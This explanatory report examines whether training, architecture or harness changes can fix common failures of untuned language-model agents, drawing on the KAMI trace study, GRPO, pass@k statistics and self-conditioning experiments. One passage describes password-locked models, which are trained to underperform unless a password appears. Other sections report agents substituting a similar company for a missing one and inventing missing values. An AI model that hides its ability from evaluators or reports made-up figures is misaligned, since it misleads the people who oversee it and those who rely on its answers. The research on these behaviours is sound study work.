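# Can training or architecture changes fix the failures of untuned language-model agents?

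## Untuned agents, and what it would mean to fix one

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search, a database or a command line. The model reads what has happened so far and writes either a tool call or an answer. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model. Agents built on different models fail in similar ways. They repeat their own errors, commit too early to one option, answer before they have the facts, or call tools that do not exist. Researchers often find these failures by testing models as their developers released them, with no training for the task. Such a test leaves open whether the failure is inherent to language models or due only to the training this one has had so far. The direct way to find out is to change the training, the network or the surrounding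 software and measure the failure again.

Most experiments of this sort use open models with a few billion parameters, because the experimenters need access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and must pay for many attempts. The best agents of late 2026 are far stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the agents that the company's own researchers use. On delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Still, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real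 tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee. Experiments on a small open model therefore can't show by themselves whether its failures are already rare in the strongest agents.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a file named README.md. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, a note on the current folder, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes a call to a tool named "shell", with a command that prints README.md. The software, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the call and the file's text to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model can now write another call,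 such as one that edits the file. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, in this case to report that the diagram is in place. If the user objects, the software adds the objection to the end of the same prompt and the loop starts again.

In a loop like this, the model relies only on the prompt. A mistaken command and its error message therefore stay in the text that informs every later choice, unless the software removes them. The prompt also keeps growing, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call can take in and produce. An agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls on a single request. When a Codex prompt passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter stand-in for the conversation, which Bolin calls compaction. The model then loses any detail the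 stand-in leaves out, unless a tool can fetch it again.

Several groups have classified agent failures, most of which can be traced to a specific point in the agent loop. For example, an agent that answers too soon has written its final message when it should have made another tool call, and one that calls a nonexistent tool has written a name that is not on the tool list in its prompt.

### What "untuned" means

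A language model usually goes through two stages of training before release. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model in the strict sense. General post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, give responses that people prefer, and often reason at length before answering. A possible third stage is training for a particular task or environment. An untuned agent is one whose model the experimenters have not put through this third stage.

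Two "untuned" agents can have very different histories, depending on what their developers did earlier. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field moved from prompting frozen models (2022 to 2023), to supervised training on tool use (2023 to 2024), to reinforcement learning (from 2024). A frozen model in an early prompting experiment had probably seen few tool calls like the ones it had to write. Almost every model released today has had some training in reasoning or in acting as an agent, and developers seldom publish the full list of tasks. Experiments that start from a true base model are less common. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one such system, ToRL, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to tool use with no other post-training first.

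The kind of post-training matters as well as the amount. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), early reinforcement learning for language models mostly optimised single responses, whereas agents need to make good decisions over many steps with only partial information. A model heavily post-trained on single responses may never have been trained on a case where the best response was to look something up first. If every training example ended in an immediate answer, post-training may even have taught the model to answer without looking things up.

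An untuned agent's failure therefore has at least three possible explanations: no training covered the situation, earlier training taught the wrong habit, or the network cannot do what the task needs. If a modest amount of new training removes the failure, the third explanation is wrong. If the failure persists, we can conclude much less, because the training may just have been badly designed or too short.

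### How training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example trajectories written by people or a stronger model. It raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. Preference optimisation trains on comparisons instead. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

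Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts and then makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. The reward is easiest to trust where a program can check the result: the code passes its tests, or the number matches the known answer. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics, and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of the field. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt competes with the group's average. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

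$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells it out, divides by the group size $G$ rather than by $G-1$.

Suppose an agent tries a task four times and only the first attempt succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failed attempt gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers the probability of those in the others, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage of larger magnitude, so on an easier task with three successes and one failure, each success gets about 0.58 and the failure gets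 about −1.73.

If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens when the task is too easy or too hard, or when the model's attempts have become too alike. This is a serious limit for agents, because a model that makes the same mistake in every attempt and always fails can't learn to avoid it from a reward for final success.

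Long trajectories also make it harder to tell which steps deserve credit. In the simplest version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a sensible search early in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding each reasoning step. When an agent uses tools, the designer can also choose between rewarding correct tool calls and rewarding correct final answers. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, argues that only a reward on the final answer can teach an agent when a tool is worth calling.

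None of this aims at a named failure mode. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents from their failures, criticises most earlier agent RL for working on the optimiser and the reward rather than choosing tasks based on the current model's errors. Targeted training does aim at a named failure, through its data, reward or task order.

### Counting successes

Papers on agents mostly report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Many also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The standard estimate comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The experimenter runs $n$ attempts at a task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ successes, and computes

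$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then averages over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 10 successes in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.67. Plugging the measured 0.10 into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives about 0.65, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut comes out too low consistently.

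The formula assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this condition because some evaluations of coding agents violate it. For an agent, each attempt must start in a fresh environment. A second attempt made after reading the error message from the first is not independent.

Comparing the two measures helps show what training has done. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large $k$ does not, the agent could already solve these tasks occasionally, and training has made it more reliable. If pass@k rises too, the agent is solving tasks that it almost never solved before. The first kind of gain is still useful to someone who runs an agent once and has no way to check the result. A variant, pass@(k,T), also limits the number of turns.

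### Where a fix can go

Most attempted fixes change the model's weights through SFT or RL. The change applies wherever the model is used, though it may work best with the prompts and tools from training.

A second option is to redesign how the network represents each token (its embeddings) or how it uses earlier tokens to predict the next one (attention). New parts nearly always need training before they are useful, so a fair test compares the new network with the old design after both have had the same training on the same data. Otherwise the training could explain the whole gain.

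The remaining place to make a fix is the harness, the software that builds the prompt, runs the tools and manages the context. If an agent calls nonexistent tools, for example, the harness can check every call against the list of tools, reject any name that is not on it, and send back the valid names. This needs no training and works for any model, but the model remains just as prone to invent tools, so the failure returns under a harness without this check. That may not matter much to someone who wants a working product, but the fix provides little evidence about what language models can learn.

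Harness changes can also increase the computation an agent uses. Codex saves computation by reusing work on the part of the prompt that has not changed since the last call, and Bolin explains that this works only if the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A harness that deletes old errors from the history would lose some of that saving each time. The model and harness are also not fully separate. Codex ships with separate instructions for particular models, so someone who swaps the model and keeps the default settings may also be changing the prompt.

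### Four tests of a fix

A higher benchmark score after training does not show that a failure mode has gone, since the score can rise for other reasons. The failure itself needs counting before and after, and a convincing fix passes four tests:

1. The failure falls on tasks that the training did not include.
2. It stays down when conditions change, for example with other tools, longer tasks or a different harness.
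3. No new failure takes its place.
4. The model's general ability survives.

Shao and colleagues give an encouraging example of transfer to unseen tasks, though it concerns accuracy rather than a failure mode. They restricted RL to questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two English-language mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on two Chinese benchmarks outside the training, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. However, all four benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, so the gains transferred only to closely related tasks.

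Agents routinely face changed conditions. For example, some of the external servers that supply Codex with tools can change their tool list mid-conversation. An agent that had learned to avoid inventing tool names by memorising one fixed list would then be relying on an outdated list.

New failures tend to come from overcorrection. An agent trained not to answer too early may keep asking questions after it has everything it needs, and an agent trained to call fewer tools may start guessing. An evaluation can detect this only if it includes tasks on which the old behaviour was right, not just those on which it was wrong.

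Loss of general ability, or catastrophic forgetting, can be drastic. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of code, which raised its pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 12.2% to 25.0%. They then trained it on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and the score fell back to 12.2%. Both stages involved far more training than a typical agent fix. Training on code and mathematics in a single stage prevented the loss and brought the HumanEval score to 29.3%, but accuracy on MATH without tools was then 12.1%, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on code first and mathematics second.

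## Comparing models as released: what the failures show and what they cannot explain

A common way to study agent failures is to run several released models on the same tasks and examine what went wrong. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, did this with three open models from 2025: IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek's V3.1. V3.1 did best by a wide margin, which Roig attributes to reinforcement learning rather than the model's size or architecture. The study describes in unusual detail how agents fail, but its evidence about why is much weaker, because released models differ in many ways at once.

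### The tasks and the scores

The tasks come from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a benchmark of routine office work that Roig (2025) had introduced shortly before in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*. Each task is a template, and a program fills in new file names, numbers and data for every trial, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The agent has 29 tools, including ones for handling files, running Python and querying databases. It gets 20 rounds and can make one tool call in each. Scoring depends only on the outcome, such as whether the agent saved the right number to the right file.

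The trace study covers ten of KAMI's 19 templates. Roig read 30 trials per model on each, 900 in all. The table shows how many of the 30 succeeded. (CSV files are tables stored as plain text.)

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create two files in a new folder | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Build a tree of folders and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Copy two lines from a long text file | 24 | 29 | 27 |
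| Copy seven lines from a longer text file | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Count customers and average their ages from one CSV file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from four CSV files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Add up one region's orders, with three irrelevant CSV files | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| Count one region's large orders in a database | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from a database | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Find revenue by product category and region, with three irrelevant tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |
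| Total out of 300 | 146 | 217 | 261 |

On the full benchmark, with about 240 trials per template, the scores were 58.5% for Granite, 74.6% for Maverick and 92.2% for V3.1.

The gaps between models vary widely by task. The last task in the table shows almost no gap, while Granite's deficit is largest on the CSV tasks, where it succeeded in 3 of 90 trials. KAMI has no dedicated tool for CSV files, so the agent has to choose to write Python. Granite usually read the file and estimated the answer from the raw text, which has almost no chance of giving the exact average of 75 ages.

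### Four kinds of failure

Roig did not start with categories, but read the traces and grouped the failures afterwards into four types.

The first failure is acting without checking. To count one region's large orders, the agent has to find the right tables and columns in a database it has never seen. Granite began by querying a table called "orders", which did not exist. It then found the real name, "enterprise_orders", using the error message and a list of tables. In some failed trials it kept guessing column names after that, although one call to another tool would have listed them. In others it left the region out of its query and counted orders from every region.

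Agents also substituted similar entities for missing ones. Two of the six database questions concern a company that may not be in the database. If it is absent, the right answer to both is zero. In some failed trials, V3.1 searched for the company, did not find it, chose another with a similar name and reported that company's figures. Roig suspects that training for helpfulness causes this, but did not test the idea. The task was also somewhat ambiguous because the instructions did not cover missing companies. When Roig told the model to assume zero in such cases and advised it to inspect the database first, V3.1's average rose from 15.9 to 26.3 out of 30.

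Roig's main example of an agent misled by distractors comes from the revenue task. The order amount is already the revenue, but V3.1 multiplied it by the product's base price in all ten of its failed trials. Roig calls the products table a distractor, but the paper's task definition marks it as required because it holds the product categories. Removing the irrelevant tables would therefore have left the misleading price column in place. V3.1 also succeeded in all 30 trials of the CSV task, which included three irrelevant files. A clearer example is a trial in which Maverick had to build a folder tree. It called a tool that returned the server's own working directory and started building there, although the instructions gave the full path to a different location.

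The last type of failure is breaking down under load. In one trial, Maverick was struggling to debug a Python script for the average-age task. It wrote a call to run the script, then made up a garbled version of the software's usual error message instead of waiting for the result. Its output soon became the word "(dictionary)" repeated over and over. On the task with four CSV files, 14 of Maverick's 28 failures ended in such loops, and Roig found no clear trigger for them. Nobody varied the load while holding the task fixed, so the category's name is a guess about the cause.

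Roig concludes that recovery from errors predicts success better than a correct start does. Some traces support this. In 21 of its 22 successful trials on the average-age task, Maverick first assumed a wrong column name, got an absurd result such as an average age of 0.0, and then fixed the code. But Roig rated each model's recovery from the same traces that showed whether it succeeded, so the rating is not an independent predictor. The study also reports no measure of agreement between readers, and the descriptions contradict each other at least once. Roig writes that Granite never tried to make several tool calls at once, yet quotes the error message for doing so when explaining Granite's failures at copying lines.

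### How much 30 trials can show

Roig cites the task with four CSV files as evidence that size matters little. Maverick, which has over 12 times as many parameters as Granite, succeeded twice in 30 trials, while Granite succeeded once.

These counts are too small to compare. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 2 successes in 30, the exact method puts the upper end at the rate $p$ for which two or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

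$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{30}{k} p^k (1-p)^{30-k} = 0.025$$

For 2 successes in 30, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 22%. At the lower end, two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, two or fewer would. For 1 success in 30, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. These results can't show which of the two models is better at this task, since even equally good models could not split three successes more evenly. V3.1's 20 successes give an interval from about 47% to 83%, well above the other two, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

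Roig's benchmark paper gives more data for Maverick, which succeeded on this task 2, 1, 4, 2, 6, 2, 4 and 4 times in eight runs of 30 trials. That is 25 out of 240, or 10.4%, with an interval from about 7% to 15%. The first run's scores match the trace study's on all ten tasks, so the 30 trials Roig read were probably that run, not the random sample the study describes. This probably introduced little bias, since every trial had fresh random values. But if Roig had read the fifth run instead, Maverick would have scored 6 out of 30, and the comparison with Granite would have looked quite different.

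The choice of task matters even more. On the other two CSV tasks, Maverick beat Granite by 22 to 0 and by 21 to 2, which chance cannot explain. These results don't show that size caused the difference, but they make it hard to argue that having 12 times as many parameters gained Maverick almost nothing.

### Did reinforcement learning make V3.1 more reliable?

The best evidence for Roig's claim is a comparison of V3.1 with its predecessor, V3. Both models have 671 billion parameters and the same architecture, yet V3 scored 59.4% on the full benchmark and V3.1 scored 92.2%. The 33-point gap must therefore come from something in the training or from how well each model suited the test.

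That result is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's model card, the developers first trained V3's base model further on long documents, in stages of 630 billion and 209 billion tokens, which could plausibly help an agent keep track of a long history. They also changed the template that formats conversations for the model. In the card, they credit the better tool use to "post-training optimization" without naming reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's release note is no more specific. Roig acknowledges among the limitations that secrecy about training prevents anyone from attributing the behaviour to specific methods.

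DeepSeek's own test scores suggest that the new training was aimed at agents. Compared with a March 2025 version of V3, V3.1 without extended reasoning rose from 45.4% to 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 13.3% to 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. It rose only from 90.5% to 91.8% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and fell from 51.3% to 49.8% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Supervised training on good agent trajectories, reinforcement learning on agent tasks, or both could produce this pattern.

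Alibaba's Qwen models provide a similar contrast. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 67.7% on KAMI in its original version with reasoning switched off, and about 88% after an update in July 2025. This is the second case of a model improving greatly between releases without changing size. It is harder to attribute the differences between models to reinforcement learning, though, because IBM's *granite-4.0-h-small* had the lowest score of the three even though its model card lists reinforcement learning among its training methods.

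The V3 contrast also does not show that size is unimportant, because both versions are very large. A model with 32 billion parameters might gain much less from the same training. To find out, someone would have to train models of several sizes in the same way.

### What else differs between releases

Network architecture is one confound. Roig describes Granite as dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. IBM's announcement describes it as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters at a time (here 9 of the 32 billion). Maverick and V3.1 are also mixtures of experts, so the study does not make the comparison Roig intended, between dense models and mixtures of experts. Granite differs from the other two in that 36 of its 40 layers replace attention with a mechanism called Mamba-2. Its pretraining data and post-training are also different, so nobody can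 attribute its weak scores to any one of these differences.

Tool format is another. In IBM's example, Granite writes a tool call with the fields "name" and "arguments", but in the KAMI traces the fields are "name" and "input". V3.1 has its own format with special markers, but in KAMI it wrote calls in the same style as Granite. Maverick's calls sit between different tags. The models may therefore have been using formats that differed to varying degrees from those they were trained on. Granite failed one very easy task, creating two files, because it left a closing brace off its first call and couldn't correct this in 19 more attempts. It might have made fewer such mistakes in its usual format, but nobody tested this.

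The software also allowed only one tool call per round, but Roig's team had accidentally deleted the line in the prompt that stated this limit. Maverick tends to make several calls at once, so it lost a round or more in most trials before it adapted. With only 20 rounds available, the lost rounds might have turned some slow successes into failures.

The wording of a prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. One version of the harder database task includes hints that advise the agent to inspect the database first and to report zero for a missing company. With the hints, V3.1's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, while the updated Qwen3 model's fell from 71.7% to 56.2% in one set of 240 trials and from 67.9% to 58.8% in another. Qwen3 therefore leads V3.1 by at least 15 points without the hints and trails it by more than 28 with them. In the benchmark paper, Roig traced Qwen3's drop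 to two changes in its behaviour. It more often capitalised values that the database stored in lower case, and it stopped looking up the stored values to check.

A tool's message can affect how well a model does on a task. When a Python script ran but printed nothing, the software returned "Code executed successfully with no output". The updated Qwen3 sometimes took this to mean that the tool was broken and tried to count words in a long file by reading it, which never worked. The smaller Llama 4 Scout did not make this mistake and scored 80.0% on that task, against 57.9% for Qwen3. From the scores alone, a reader might conclude that Qwen3 was worse at finding words in a file.

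### Why failing when prompted does not prove inability

Granite failed all 30 trials of the task with one CSV file, but it almost certainly had the skill the task required and didn't use it. It wrote working Python in one trial of the harder task with four files, and in two trials of the task with irrelevant files.

Changes to the prompt or settings also raised scores without altering the models' weights. For the simpler database task, Roig told the agents to inspect the database first and gave a confusing column a clearer name. The average across all models rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters and reasoning switched off, went from about 1 to 26. The new column name made the task itself easier, so not all of the gain reflects hidden ability. Switching on reasoning raised the same model's score on the whole benchmark from 37.8% to 50.5%, though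 it then wrote about 14 times as many tokens.

Getting a model to show an ability that it already has is called elicitation. Prompts are a limited tool for this, since the experimenter has to think of the right words, and fine-tuning can reach behaviour that no prompt has brought out. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They deliberately trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The training data were

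$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a weak model and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is an answer from a strong one. With the password before and after the problem, the model learned to imitate the strong answers. Otherwise it learned to imitate the weak ones. To stop it from reacting to just any odd text around the problem, the experimenters put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples.

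An evaluator without the password would see a consistently poor model, yet light fine-tuning often recovered the hidden ability. The experimenters knew the ability was already there because the password brought it out before this fine-tuning. A model can therefore fail consistently under ordinary prompts and still need only a little training to succeed.

It is less clear how far this applies to agents like Granite. The locked models had learned to underperform from one recent round of fine-tuning, and a second round may undo such a change unusually easily. An ordinary agent may fail because it never acquired the skill, in which case successful training has taught it something new. The amount of training needed gives some indication of which happened. If a few dozen examples of database work also led Granite to use Python on CSV files, it would be strange to say they taught it Python. But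 if the same improvement took tens of thousands of CSV examples, it would be hard to tell whether they taught Granite the skill or elicited one it already had.

### Failures that recur across benchmarks

Several surveys from 2026 show that the failures Roig reported also occur outside KAMI. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and groups over sixty named failure categories into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves. Many of the findings resemble Roig's. On one benchmark, models invented plausible values for missing information instead of asking the user. In another study, web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks were placed inside a long history, mostly because they lost track of the goal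 and got stuck in loops.

In *TRACE* (2026), Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks. They sorted the failures into three groups, which were failures in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in judging the outcome. They also found patterns that recur across benchmarks and model families.

When the same failure recurs across benchmarks, some explanations become unlikely. A bug in Roig's software can't explain why agents on other benchmarks invent missing values. But many explanations remain, because the agents have so much in common. Nearly all of them learned to predict text from similar data. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, most also run in the same basic loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. And many benchmarks leave out information that a person would ask for. Any of these could produce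 the same failure everywhere. The researchers who found that models invent missing values blamed next-token prediction, but almost every language model learns that way, so it can't explain why some models invent values more than others.

A single error category can also combine different kinds of failure. Albayaydh and colleagues put invented function names in the same category as making the wrong number of function calls, although a check against the tool list would catch only the invented names. The interface can also have a large effect on the number of errors. On one part of a function-calling benchmark, models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average when they used their built-in function-calling mode, and about 21 times when they wrote the calls as ordinary text.

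Roy Chowdhury and colleagues go further and attribute recurring failures to weak capabilities, such as self-correction or state-tracking. This is close to circular if the failures themselves are the evidence for the weakness. Saying that an agent repeats a failed call because it is bad at self-correction only restates that it didn't correct itself. To test whether weak self-correction explains the failures, researchers would have to measure it separately, or change it and see whether the failures go away.

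Some newer taxonomies try to separate the symptoms of a failure from its source. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failures from the literature and 1,196 from GitHub, and records the part of the system responsible separately from the type of failure and the stage where it occurred. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) emphasizes that one bad step can set off a cascade, so the error a reader notices may come long after the step that caused it. Still, assigning responsibility after the fact requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

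Interventions can test that judgement. *LUMINA* (2026) used "oracle interventions", which supply one skill to the agent from outside, and measured how much the success rate improved. The interventions generally helped, but the gain depended on the size of the model and on the environment, so no single missing skill was the main obstacle everywhere. *LUMINA* also found that agents could choose a good action at most steps and still fail most long tasks. For example, an agent that is right at 97% of steps and can't recover from any mistake completes a 20-step task only 54% of the time. Other experiments also test a suspected cause directly, by changing the history that an agent reads or by giving copies of one model different training.

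## Errors that breed errors in long tasks

The 54% figure for a 20-step task assumes that the agent is equally likely to err at every step. Long tasks would go worse than that if each error made further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language models a very simple task and changing the record of their earlier answers. The models made more errors when the record contained more errors, which the paper calls self-conditioning. The effect disappeared when models reasoned before each answer, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the reasoning setup was responsible.

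### The horizon formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. To find the length of task that it completes with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides. This gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, or

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a task of $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would look minor on a benchmark of short tasks, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

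The formula assumes that step accuracy stays the same whatever happened earlier and that the agent never corrects an error. An agent will do better than the formula predicts if it fixes some of its mistakes, and worse than its early steps suggest if its accuracy falls during the task.

The first assumption is hard to check using success rates on real tasks. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant error rate per minute of human working time could explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the error rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data can't support this conclusion because they mix tasks of different difficulty.

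For example, suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. An agent's success rate halves with each extra hour of task length on the hard tasks, and with every eight extra hours on the easy ones. Its average success rate falls from 71% to 55% between one-hour and two-hour tasks, but only from 25% to 23% between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable late in a task, although its error rate is constant within each task.

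Repeated runs of the same task give more information, and Zhao used them to reanalyse data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. In one release of the data, the results for five leading models are evidence against a constant or falling error rate. In a newer release, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Even a clear result could mean only that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI, so Zhao calls for experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

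### The running-sum task

The task designed by Sinha and colleagues can run to any length without getting harder. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the totals are 88 and then 57. The task tests only execution, because the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs and the sequence of words supplies the plan.

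The experimenters tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a model with constant accuracy would fail this soon only if it were right on at most about 95.5% of turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

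Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. Models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers supplied in the prompt, and the decline was worse when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

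### Changing the record

Accuracy could be falling for at least two reasons: the prompt gets longer, and it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong, let the model continue, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total in the record, even if that total is wrong. An old error therefore doesn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

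Let $A_1$ be accuracy on the first turn and $A_{100}(e)$ accuracy on turn 100 when a share $e$ of the earlier answers are wrong. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{long context}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{self-conditioning}}$$

If the model's history contains no errors, any drop in performance as the task goes on must come from the greater length or something that goes with it. Adding errors to the history while keeping the number of turns fixed then measures self-conditioning, the tendency of earlier errors to cause later ones.

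Both parts mattered, but they depended on model size in different ways. With an error-free record, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect. But the accuracy of these three fell steadily as the share of errors in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that size makes self-conditioning worse, though a model that starts near 100% also has more accuracy to lose.

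One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to write the most likely continuation of a text. If the text contains many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same tendency helps when the prompt contains good examples to imitate.

The scoring would count a correct total as an error if the previous total was wrong, because the answer doesn't follow from it. This is unlikely to explain the errors, because the model would have had to notice the mistake and add up a hundred dictionary values from scratch. Without reasoning, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six in one turn.

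The artificial record is a more serious limitation. *Experience Rot* (2026) compares records written by researchers with agents' real ones, in a setting where experience from an earlier task had gone out of date. Agents succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves. When they were given a hand-written record of that task that included a check of the result, they succeeded 88% of the time, largely because they copied the check. When the record left out the check, they succeeded 58% of the time. An artificial list of running totals can differ from a real one in fewer ways, but injected errors may still have a stronger or weaker effect than a model's natural ones.

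### What self-conditioning does not explain

Self-conditioning can't explain why the first error comes so soon, since the record contains no errors until then. The horizon in the running-sum task counts only runs with no mistakes, so it would be just as short without self-conditioning. Self-conditioning matters for tasks where an agent can make an error and still finish.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides some evidence that accuracy can fall during a long task even when the model has made no earlier errors. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a list of 400 records and had to flag any code it had seen before. On steps with no earlier error of any type, its error rate on this part of the task rose from about 0.1% in the first 200 steps to about 1.3% afterwards. The later figure is based on five errors, though a second machine gave a similar result.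 The late steps also included harder cases, such as codes last seen 300 steps earlier.

If the average error rate stays the same, positive correlation between step errors makes failure on long tasks less likely. With a 10% error rate and independent errors, 35% of ten-step attempts contain no error. If the errors instead all fall in the same tenth of attempts, 90% contain none. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) infers from a steep fall in reliability that step errors are positively correlated, but claims that this makes failure on long tasks exponentially more likely. Self-conditioning does its harm by raising the average error rate rather than by making errors cluster.

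### Copying an old mistake

An agent can also carry an old mistake forward without making a new one. In Serval's task, the model had to number each record. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, until Serval raised one number in its past answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When the software gave the correct number before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. Under the running-sum scoring, continuing from a wrong number would count as correct, so this is not self-conditioning, though it would still ruin a real task.

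Some agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured this tendency in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the models put a probability of 0.06 on the one that would fail. That probability rose to 0.54 after the record showed the call and its error message.

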